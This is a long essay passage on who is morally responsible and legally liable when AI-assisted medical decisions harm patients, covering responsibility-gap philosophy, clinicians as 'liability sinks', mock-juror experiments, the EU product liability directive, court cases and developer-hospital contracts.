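In 2004, Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where it seems someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Giubilini (2025) writes in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* that Matthias was thinking of machines that change their own rules while in use. A manufacturer normally answers for a machine because it determined how the machine would behave. If the machine then rewrites its rules, neither the manufacturer nor the user has enough control to take responsibility for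 what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is medical, but it isn't a very good example of a responsibility gap. A program that looks for lung cancer misses as few tumours as possible but raises more false alarms. That may be the right balance overall, but a healthy person who gets a false alarm can face large bills and the side effects of needless treatment, and apparently nobody is responsible. But somebody chose that balance and knew that some healthy people would suffer for it, even if they couldn't know which ones, so they had both control and knowledge. The insulin case fits Matthias's argument better, because nobody foresaw the harm.

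Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers neither intended nor foresaw the attack, the commander couldn't control it, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, since somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

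The argument is different in medicine because a doctor usually stands between the AI's output and the patient, so at least one person chose to act. Not using the machine also has different consequences. An army that leaves Sparrow's aircraft on the ground spares the soldiers who want to surrender, whereas a hospital that refuses an accurate diagnostic tool will miss some cancers it could have found. So even if AI creates a responsibility gap in medicine, it doesn't follow that hospitals should give it up.

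Many medical tools also keep the same rules between updates, which removes Matthias's original worry about machines that change their own rules, but they can still be opaque. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* (2024) points out that health professionals ordinarily believe their advice will help the patient and can explain why. When the advice comes from a deep neural network whose workings nobody can follow, they may have no such explanation, and so find it hard to take responsibility for the advice. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, agree that opaque systems create responsibility gaps in healthcare.

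### The case against a gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies this. On his view, as Giubilini describes it, someone who chooses to rely on AI helps to cause the result, and others can fairly hold them to account for it. The system's opacity is one of the things that person should have considered before relying on it. The doctor in the insulin case didn't know about the system's weakness, but she knew she couldn't see how it worked and went ahead anyway. She is a bit like a motorist who sets off in thick fog, knowing that he might not see a pedestrian.

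Like Babic and colleagues, Tigard thinks human decisions are often no more transparent than AI decisions. A doctor with an unconscious bias may not know why she took one patient's pain less seriously than another's, but people still hold her responsible.

The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors already use many treatments they can't explain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully understanding how it works, but few people would think this excuses a psychiatrist who prescribes too much.

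A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but she knows from trials how often it helps, what level in the blood is dangerous and which patients shouldn't take it. The doctor using the diabetes system lacks that kind of information. London's point therefore shows that a doctor can be responsible without knowing how a tool works, but not that she can be to blame when she hasn't been told, and couldn't have found out, which patients it fails for. London may well accept this, since he puts great weight on testing such systems properly.

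The motorist in the fog could also choose whether to drive, but a doctor may not be able to choose whether to see an AI recommendation. A hospital may build the diabetes system into its records so that the recommendation appears whenever she opens a diabetic patient's file. She can reject it, but Lawton and colleagues note that it may make her doubt her own assessment. Tigard's argument is much stronger for a doctor who decides by herself to put a patient's details into a chatbot.

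### Owing an answer without deserving blame

Giubilini doesn't take a side on whether there is a gap. He argues instead that the two camps may be talking about different kinds of responsibility. He relies on an account by the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, on which someone is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

1. They caused the harm or helped to cause it.
2. They had an obligation to prevent it.

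Neither condition requires fault. Kiener's main example, which comes from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but it would be shocking if he drove on to his next delivery without a word to the family. He owes them an explanation and at least an apology. By contrast, someone who opens a door and smashes a vase standing behind it owes nothing, in Kiener's view, because people have no general obligation to guard against vases behind doors.

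Doctors have an obligation to prevent harm to their patients, and a doctor who follows a mistaken AI recommendation has helped to cause the harm. She is therefore answerable to the patient even if she did nothing wrong. She may have a good answer, for example that the system makes this kind of decision better than she does and that using it was in the patient's interest. If the patient and the doctor's professional body accept that answer, they excuse her, which they can do only because she owed them one.

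Giubilini replies that those who deny the responsibility gap are right if a doctor's responsibility consists in being answerable and accountable, but that they haven't shown that anybody is to blame. This seems correct, and it makes the gap look less alarming, since patients at least get an explanation. It leaves open how much an explanation is worth. A patient who wants to make sure that the same harm never happens to anyone else gets little from a doctor who can't change the system.

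Lang and colleagues also object that saying a doctor met the standard of care by using the AI assumes that the standard is high enough, which it may not be. Suppose a tool misses 6 cancers in 100 and doctors without it miss 10. A doctor who uses the tool has chosen the better method, but 6 may still be more than patients should have to accept. Giubilini answers that patients would then have to be entitled to some minimum accuracy. If reaching it takes more time, staff and equipment, the responsibility lies mostly with the health system and the politicians who fund it, rather than with the doctor.

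John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In some decisions, such as who gets the last intensive care bed, every option wrongs someone, and leaving the choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of having made it. But the family of the patient who didn't get the bed will still ask why, and someone at the hospital still made the decision to let a machine choose.

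Philosophers can't settle the matter partly because they disagreed about responsibility long before AI. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute to an older one about the significance of reactions such as resentment. Someone who thinks blame is mainly about whether resentment is justified may find no one whom the patient with the broken hip could fairly resent, while someone who cares more about explanation and amends will find several people who owe her both.

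### The clinician as the one who answers

The clinician is traditionally held responsible. Of the 140 papers that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 27 discussed accountability, and 13 of those agreed that the clinician remains responsible. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (2026), an article on AI in gastroenterology, says that responsibility should stay with health professionals and their institutions.

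Holding the clinician responsible has advantages. The patient knows whom to ask, and the clinician is often the last person who can stop a mistake. Responsibility may also make clinicians more careful, which fits the finding mentioned earlier that accountability reduces automation bias.

However, clinicians have much less power over the outcome than this suggests. The doctor in the insulin case can reject a recommendation for her patient, but she can't correct the training data or choose a different product, and she probably has ten minutes for the whole appointment. Supervising the AI also adds work. George (2026), in *Responsible Health-AI*, retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, in which a hospital uses a robot to collect urine samples so that staff can avoid an unpleasant job. The health professional is still responsible for the whole process and now has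 to supervise the robot, which brings extra tasks and new worries.

A clinician's power to check an AI's results may also shrink over time. In *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box*, Große (2026), a medical student, recalls her supervising cardiologist saying that her generation might be one of the last to learn to listen to the heart properly, because AI stethoscopes would take over. A doctor who never learned to recognise a faulty valve by its sound could still sign off the AI's result, but she could not check it by listening to the heart herself.

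### The developer and the hospital

Developers have the most power over how a system works in general. They choose the training data, decide which groups to test the system on and write the warnings. If the diabetes system is wrong for a whole ethnic group, only the developer can really fix it. But a developer has almost no power over what happens to a particular patient, and even less if a doctor uses a general-purpose LLM for something it wasn't designed to do.

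*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) argues that software companies currently have no reason to improve their systems beyond what is profitable. A company may knowingly sell a flawed product and accept the cost of lawsuits if that is more profitable. Professional regulators can remove a bad doctor from practice, and the article says nothing comparable exists for software companies. That claim is too strong for products that device regulators review, since they can keep a product off the market. It is closer to the truth for the many tools they do not review.

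Hospitals can see what happens to all of their patients, which neither individual doctors nor developers can do. A doctor who sees one patient on insulin collapse may think it was bad luck, but a hospital that compares 400 patients on insulin can notice that most of the collapses are in one group. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a health provider complained about health systems that install a model and then forget about it. The provider said the organisation is also accountable if the model "breaks six months later" and clinicians start prescribing the wrong thing.

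If no clinician reviewed the case, as may happen in the retinal screening programme described earlier, the managers who chose the algorithm have to answer for its mistakes. Giubilini discusses only cases where a person makes the final decision, but thinks his points could plausibly apply to whole health systems too. Whether the managers also deserve blame depends on what they knew about the error rate and the alternatives. A screening programme that misses 5% of cases may be far better than appointments that half the patients never attend.

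Still, hospitals differ in what they can do. A large university hospital may have a team of data scientists, while a small rural one may have nobody who could test the diabetes system. The rural hospital can refuse to buy the system, but then its patients go without whatever benefit it brings.

### What happens to a duty that everyone shares

Since power over an outcome is divided, it seems natural to divide the responsibility too. Lang and colleagues propose "shared responsibilization", in which developers, clinicians and others choose to take responsibility for these harms together, even if none of them is to blame. Kiener reaches a similar conclusion through his account of answerability. He thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because so many people helped to cause the harm and had an obligation to prevent it.

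This option best matches who actually has power, but it has a well-known weakness. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (2026), a review, reports that responsibility is so dispersed among developers, clinicians, institutions and regulators that it is hard to identify who should answer for an error. Some people in the focus groups just mentioned also feared that patients would be left wondering who was responsible for their care.

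People can also do a duty less well when they share it. Suppose the developer, the hospital and the doctors would each have an 80% chance of noticing that the diabetes system fails one group of patients, if each thought that nobody else was checking. If all three check independently and with that much care, the chance that at least one notices is 99.2%. But if each relaxes because the others are also checking, and the individual chance drops to 40%, the combined chance is only 78.4%, slightly worse than with a single careful checker.

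The remedy is to divide the duty into parts and assign each part to someone. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), a review of AI ethics in radiology and oncology, recommends explicit roles for each tool, clear lines of accountability and logs for tracing what happened. For the diabetes system, the developer could be required to report its accuracy for each ethnic group before selling it. A named manager could compare its recommendations with patients' results every three months. The doctor would ask about the patient's wishes and other illnesses, and one named person would have to talk to the patient if something went wrong.

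Each of them could then fail at something specific, which makes blame possible again. Some patients would still be harmed even though everyone did their part. The hospital can apologise to those patients, explain what happened and pay compensation without pretending that someone was at fault.

### Why the blame may fall on the clinician anyway

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving complex automated systems and how the media covered them. In one, the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. It is easy to blame the pilots for such an accident and overlook a design that left them to control a difficult aircraft with almost no warning.

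Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the operator is the most visible person involved.

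Lawton and colleagues apply this idea to medicine and focus on legal responsibility. They fear that clinicians will become "liability sinks" for AI, absorbing the legal consequences of recommendations they had little part in, as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from an electronic device. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists his own exposure to this risk in the paper's declaration of interests. They compare the doctor to a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions switched itself off less than a second before the impact. In theory the driver was in control at the moment of the crash, but had too little time to do much.

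The comparison isn't exact, because a doctor usually has longer than that, but she still has to work out what to do with the time. If she can't see why the system recommends insulin, she can either treat it as a knowledgeable colleague or ignore it. Making up her own mind first helps only if the system then agrees with her. If it disagrees, she faces the same choice.

A serious mistake can harm clinicians psychologically as well as financially, and an employer's insurance doesn't remove the psychological harm. Doctors involved often feel responsible even when the organisation was at fault, and some develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Many cope by learning from what happened. Lawton and colleagues point out that this is hard if nobody can explain why the AI was wrong, and that a doctor may learn only never to use it again. That would also be bad for patients if the system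 was usually right.

They suggest that the system could predict the patient's blood sugar and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin. The doctor and patient could then discuss which treatment they prefer. The doctor would have a real decision to make, and could more fairly answer for it. The predictions could still be wrong for the same ethnic groups as the recommendations were.

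The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in *The BMJ* in May 2026 that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It lets AI into hospitals faster, but relies on doctors who barely have enough time for their patients to also reliably catch the errors of complex software. A company can also save money by leaving the final decision to a doctor. Lawton and colleagues note that a product sold as support for clinicians, rather than as a diagnostic tool, gets to market faster and at lower cost.

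With the risk scores that hospitals build themselves, the responsibility moves from the hospital's managers and analysts to its own doctors.

These warnings are plausible, but they rest mostly on arguments and comparisons with other industries. Neither paper counts how often clinicians have taken the blame for an AI system's mistake. The criticism also depends on how well clinicians catch errors, which a later section examines. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, describes their oversight as mostly symbolic reassurance. If that is right, a doctor's signature is weak evidence of how much control she had. If clinicians do catch most errors, it is fairer to hold them responsible for the ones they miss. Some doctors who approve a bad recommendation are careless, and they shouldn't be able to blame the software.

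### What clinicians and patients say

Many clinicians accept the responsibility that these writers consider unfair to them. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one AI expert. A few found it unclear who should answer for an AI tool's mistake, but several were firm that they themselves should. One said of a wrongly interpreted scan that "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". One participant said developers were responsible for training on enough data, testing against established benchmarks and keeping false positives low.

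*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports the views of 40 clinicians, managers and AI developers at one NHS trust in the English West Midlands. Of these, 28 (70%) thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 (57.5%) thought accountability should be partly shared with developers or the institution. At least 11 people therefore held both views, which are compatible because primary responsibility need not be sole responsibility. One junior doctor who used AI to read chest X-rays worried that if it led to a needless invasive test, "patients might blame me, not the system".

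Some staff at the trust also complained that the hospital's formal process for investigating serious incidents doesn't include the AI systems' logs. An investigator might therefore see that a doctor ordered the wrong test without seeing what the software had recommended, which could create a moral crumple zone without anyone intending it.

Patients are largely missing from this research. An exception is *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 11 Dutch cardiologists and trainees and 20 patients about a system for ruling out heart disease. All but one of the cardiologists thought the clinician should remain fully responsible, compared with 11 of the 20 patients. Four patients wanted the clinician and the developer to share responsibility, with the developer answering for the algorithm's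 result and the clinician for how they used it. Three thought that they themselves had final responsibility for the decision, though the clinician would answer for a false result. One patient wanted doctors to be responsible for the algorithm's mistakes because, the patient said, it would keep them alert.

The study is small, and its interviews took place between September 2020 and May 2021, before most people had used an AI chatbot. The system wasn't yet in use, so nobody was describing an actual mistake, and people might feel differently after a missed heart attack. The cardiologists' near-agreement doesn't show that the arrangement is fair, since a profession that wants to keep the final decision has a reason to accept the responsibility that comes with it.

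Some of the cardiologists were uneasy about carrying full responsibility for a system that is neither transparent nor perfectly accurate. One said responsibility would depend on how much freedom the hospital left them. This cardiologist didn't think the doctor would still be responsible if strict rules required one course of action for every patient with a score above 6 and another for everyone below it.

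## Who is legally liable when an AI-assisted decision harms a patient?

The patient who broke her hip after an AI system recommended insulin she didn't need may want an explanation, and money for her care and lost earnings. To get the money, she has to show that someone is legally liable. She could claim against the doctor for negligence, against the developer for a defective product, or against the hospital for its own failings or those of its staff. The details vary between countries, and in the US between states. For any of these claims, she has to connect her injury to something a person or company did, and much of the evidence is in software she can't inspect.

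### Negligence by the doctor

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the US and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured her. Doctors clearly owe their patients a duty, so the dispute is usually over whether they breached it. A breach means falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In the US, a lay jury usually decides this after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the matter. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical.

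There is often no settled practice for using AI against which to judge a doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. For now, a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a correct one. In the insulin case, the patient's expert might argue that a careful doctor would have checked the recommendation against recent blood tests. The doctor's expert might reply that most colleagues accepted such recommendations without checking them. Neither could cite an agreed rule on how much checking is enough.

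A patient can lose a claim even when the breach of duty is obvious, because the patient must also prove that the breach caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott*, which Britain's highest court decided in 2005, a doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. The delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. The man lost his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. A patient whose doctor dismissed a correct AI warning could lose for the same reason, though some American states compensate patients for a lost chance.

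### A defective product

In a product liability claim, the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. American law recognises defects in design, warnings and manufacture. To prove a design defect, she often has to show that the developer could reasonably have designed the product more safely. For the diabetes system, she would need to show that different training data would have made it accurate for people of her ethnic background. To do that, she would need access to the model and an expert who can test it.

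Every diagnostic tool makes some mistakes, so one wrong recommendation doesn't prove a defect. If the system is wrong for 3% of patients in every group, a patient harmed by a wrong recommendation may just have been unlucky. If it is wrong for 3% of patients in most groups but 15% in hers, she has a much better case, but she can't learn those error rates from her own medical record.

American courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product, since it can look more like a service or information. Developers can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient. If the diabetes system's manual mentioned the weakness on page 80, the company's lawyers would argue that the doctor should have read it.

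In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the safety of a device that passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market through a lighter review, and general-purpose LLMs usually get no FDA review, so the ruling protects few developers of medical AI.

### The hospital's liability

An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This helps patients because a hospital can pay more than a doctor. In England, the patient usually claims against the NHS organisation that employs the doctor. In the US, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which gives the hospital a possible defence.

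Vicarious liability doesn't help the patient if no employee was negligent. If the doctor reasonably accepted the software's recommendation and it was wrong, the hospital isn't vicariously liable for the software's error, because software isn't an employee.

The patient could instead argue that the hospital was negligent in choosing, testing or maintaining the system. Conteh and colleagues report that autonomous radiology systems have become substantially less accurate in hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training data. Now that researchers have documented this drop in accuracy, a hospital that skipped local testing will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. But the patient also has to show that a reasonable test would have revealed the weakness, which is doubtful if the hospital treats few people from her group.

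### Eight possible cases

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) is the best-known analysis of a doctor's position. It starts from the rule, as Radiology Business summarises it, that doctors are liable only if they depart from the standard of care and injure someone as a result. The AI's advice may match standard care or depart from it, it may be right or wrong, and the doctor may follow or reject it, which gives eight cases. The table assumes that there are only two possible treatments and that the wrong one always harms the patient. Its last column shows what would happen if following the AI became the standard of care.

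| AI recommends | The advice is | The doctor | The patient is | Liable under today's standard? | Liable if following AI is the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows it | Unharmed | No | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | No | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Unharmed | No | No |
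| Nonstandard care | Right | Follows it | Unharmed | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | Yes | No |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Unharmed | No | No |

Price and colleagues give the example of a woman with ovarian cancer for whom an AI system recommends five times the usual dose of chemotherapy. Her doctor is liable if that dose is given and injures her, but not if she gets the usual dose when the higher one would have saved her. Doctors who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Patients may then miss out on the benefit of AI that outperforms humans, as MedTech Dive notes in its account of the article.

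In this table, a doctor who always gives standard care is never liable under today's standard, whatever the AI recommends. If following the AI's recommendations became the standard, a doctor who always followed them would never be liable. Neither rule rewards a doctor for working out whether the AI is right about a particular patient.

The law would probably change in stages. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expect courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they hold doctors liable for rejecting its advice. Between those two stages, a doctor could either give an unusual dose on the AI's advice or refuse to give it, without being liable. An injured patient would then have to claim against the developer or the hospital.

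The table fits treatment decisions better than the reading of scans, because a drug usually has a standard dose. There is no standard answer to whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, so the law instead expects a certain level of skill from whoever reads it.

### What mock jurors think of following AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the theory on 2,000 American adults. Each read one version of the chemotherapy case, in which the AI recommended 900 mg or 4,500 mg every three weeks and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with adults in the US and Germany. The table shows the average ratings; higher numbers mean less blame.

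| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Followed nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

A doctor who rejects the nonstandard dose gives the standard one, which should be the safe choice under the rule that Price and colleagues describe. Participants rated this decision no better than accepting the nonstandard dose, and in 2020 they rated it slightly worse. Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability law may be less of a barrier to using AI than legal scholars feared, and may even encourage doctors to follow its advice.

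Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points the first time to 0.71 the second. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because doctors like them advise German courts. The physicians rated the reasonableness of following standard AI advice at 6.03 and of rejecting it at 5.31. They considered following nonstandard advice about as reasonable as following standard advice. If court experts share this view, German doctors may already have some protection when they follow AI advice that departs from the guidelines.

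Unlike jurors reaching a verdict, participants gave these ratings without hearing rival experts or discussing the case with each other. In the repeat experiment, they were also told to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which a real patient would have to prove.

### Missing what the AI found

For radiologists, the legal danger is missing something that the AI detected. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality in another. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

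In the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the story. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% did when the AI had found it.

This may be reasonable, since an AI system's correct flag is some evidence that a careful person could have seen the bleed. But jurors also need to know how often the system raises false alarms. At the more sensitive setting of the ECG tool described earlier, 990 of 1,080 alarms were false, so a doctor who dismissed one would usually be right. A juror who sees only the one correct alarm may think the doctor ignored an obvious warning.

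Telling participants about the AI's error rates helped the radiologists. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when told how often scans that the AI passes as clear contain a bleed. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and are more sympathetic to radiologists once they know that it makes mistakes. A defence lawyer can use such figures only if someone has measured them, preferably at the hospital where the mistake happened.

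Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how jurors judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up experiment from March 2026 with 282 mock jurors. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged a scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered brain damage. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, before and after seeing it. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who read it once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

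A hospital could reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings, but the experiment doesn't show that this would save any patients, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. The second reading also takes time that another patient might need. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out that radiologists have a reason to agree with the AI, because they face so much legal risk if they disagree and are wrong, and that patients may then go through needless tests and worry.

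Hospitals face a similar reaction. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people about harm such as a missed pneumonia. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, people held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. A companion study compared three ways of working: the AI did most of the task with limited oversight, the doctor reviewed the AI's result, or the doctor combined the AI's output with their own assessment. People blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less likely to complain, when the doctor made their own assessment.

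Tobia and colleagues found that people often approve of doctors who follow AI, but they asked about a doctor in a hospital where everyone already used the system. Choi and colleagues asked about the hospital that had introduced it. The two findings may be compatible, because people may think it reasonable for a doctor to follow the hospital's software and still blame the hospital if the software is wrong. Choi and colleagues suggest that hospitals present AI as part of a collaborative process. That is fair if doctors actually work that way, but a hospital whose doctors approve 200 results an hour would be misleading its patients.

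Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue in *Calibrating AI Reliance* (2025) that physicians who use AI face a superhuman expectation. They have to know when to trust a system and when to override it, often without seeing how it reached its answer, and are judged afterwards by people who know the right answer. Patil and colleagues want hospitals to provide training, guidelines and feedback on past decisions instead of leaving each doctor to work this out alone.

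Junior doctors mostly expect to be held responsible, like the clinicians interviewed in the studies described earlier. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of junior doctors thought the clinician alone would be responsible for harm involving AI, 48% thought the clinician would share responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both, and none thought the developer alone would be responsible.

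### The European Union's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make claims against developers easier. It replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly counts software as a product. Pliauskaite (2024) notes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that this includes AI systems and software used online as a service. Free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

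The directive applies to products placed on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither law, since the old one covers only products from before 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap by moving the date back one day. Patients won't all benefit at once, because a diabetes system launched in November 2026, for example, will still fall under the old law.

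Under the new directive, the patient with the broken hip wouldn't need to prove that the company was careless. She would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
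2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the system is defective. The same applies if she shows that the system breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of harm.
3. If the system is defective and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

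The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence would be hard to use in the insulin case, because the engineers could have found the problem by comparing results between ethnic groups.

A company remains liable for defects in software updates that it controls, and for failing to supply updates that the product needs to stay safe. Another party's mistake doesn't reduce the company's liability to the patient, so it couldn't pay her less because a doctor approved the recommendation. That removes some of the legal advantage of having a doctor approve recommendations. Developers would still have a reason to sell their products as mere support for clinicians, since courts consider a product's instructions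 and foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective.

Under the directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use is also a manufacturer. A private hospital that builds its own sepsis score could therefore be liable as one. A public hospital's liability is less clear, because the rule on first use covers only commercial activity.

None of this helps a patient who complains that a doctor or hospital used a good system badly. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption that a person's fault caused the AI's harmful output, and let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable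 agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. In May one of the Parliament's committees called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

Negligence claims involving AI therefore still depend on each country's law. A patient may find it easier to sue the AI's developer than the hospital that treated her.

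### Cases in court

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and Penn State notes that the rest can take years. This is partly why researchers use mock jurors. When Mello and Guha studied American court cases for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), they had to rely largely on disputes about ordinary software.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The regulator of British doctors has also received complaints about doctors misusing AI. A claim doesn't establish that AI caused the harm. Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation, and give a reason other than that the system produced it.

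In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families claimed that an insurer had used an algorithm to stop paying for elderly patients' care after they left hospital. In 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims because Medicare law overrode them, but let them sue for breach of contract. The insurer's documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions. Although the case was not about a doctor using a diagnostic tool, a hospital that promises patients a doctor's judgement might face a similar argument if software makes the decision in practice.

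In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling by one trial court, but other courts might apply the same reasoning to a medical chatbot. They would then have to decide whether advice to take a dangerous dose is a design flaw or an expressed idea, which seems hard when the product consists of advice.

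### Contracts that move the cost to hospitals

A contract between a developer and a hospital can change who ultimately pays. The developer may refuse to guarantee that the software is accurate, require clinicians to check every output, and cap what it owes the hospital. An indemnity clause can also require the hospital to reimburse the developer for claims patients bring against the developer.

Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for an AI system, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. A patient wins $3 million from the hospital, and the hospital and developer are equally at fault. Without the cap, the hospital could recover $1.5 million from the developer. The cap reduces that to $200,000, so the hospital bears the other $2.8 million. If the contract also makes the hospital indemnify the developer, the hospital may have to pay the whole amount, even if the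 patient sues the developer directly.

Developers have some good reasons for such terms. They can't control whether a hospital trains its staff or uses the system on the right patients, and a small company could go bankrupt after one large claim. But a developer that pays almost nothing for its mistakes has less reason to fix them. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate over indemnity and insurance before they buy. A large university hospital may be able to do so, but a small rural one may have to accept the standard contract.

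The EU directive stops a company from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, but gives businesses more freedom to decide among themselves who bears the cost. For example, a small software company can agree with the manufacturer of a larger device that the manufacturer won't reclaim compensation from the software company. The patient is still compensated, but the manufacturer may bear the cost of the software company's error.

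### Liability without fault

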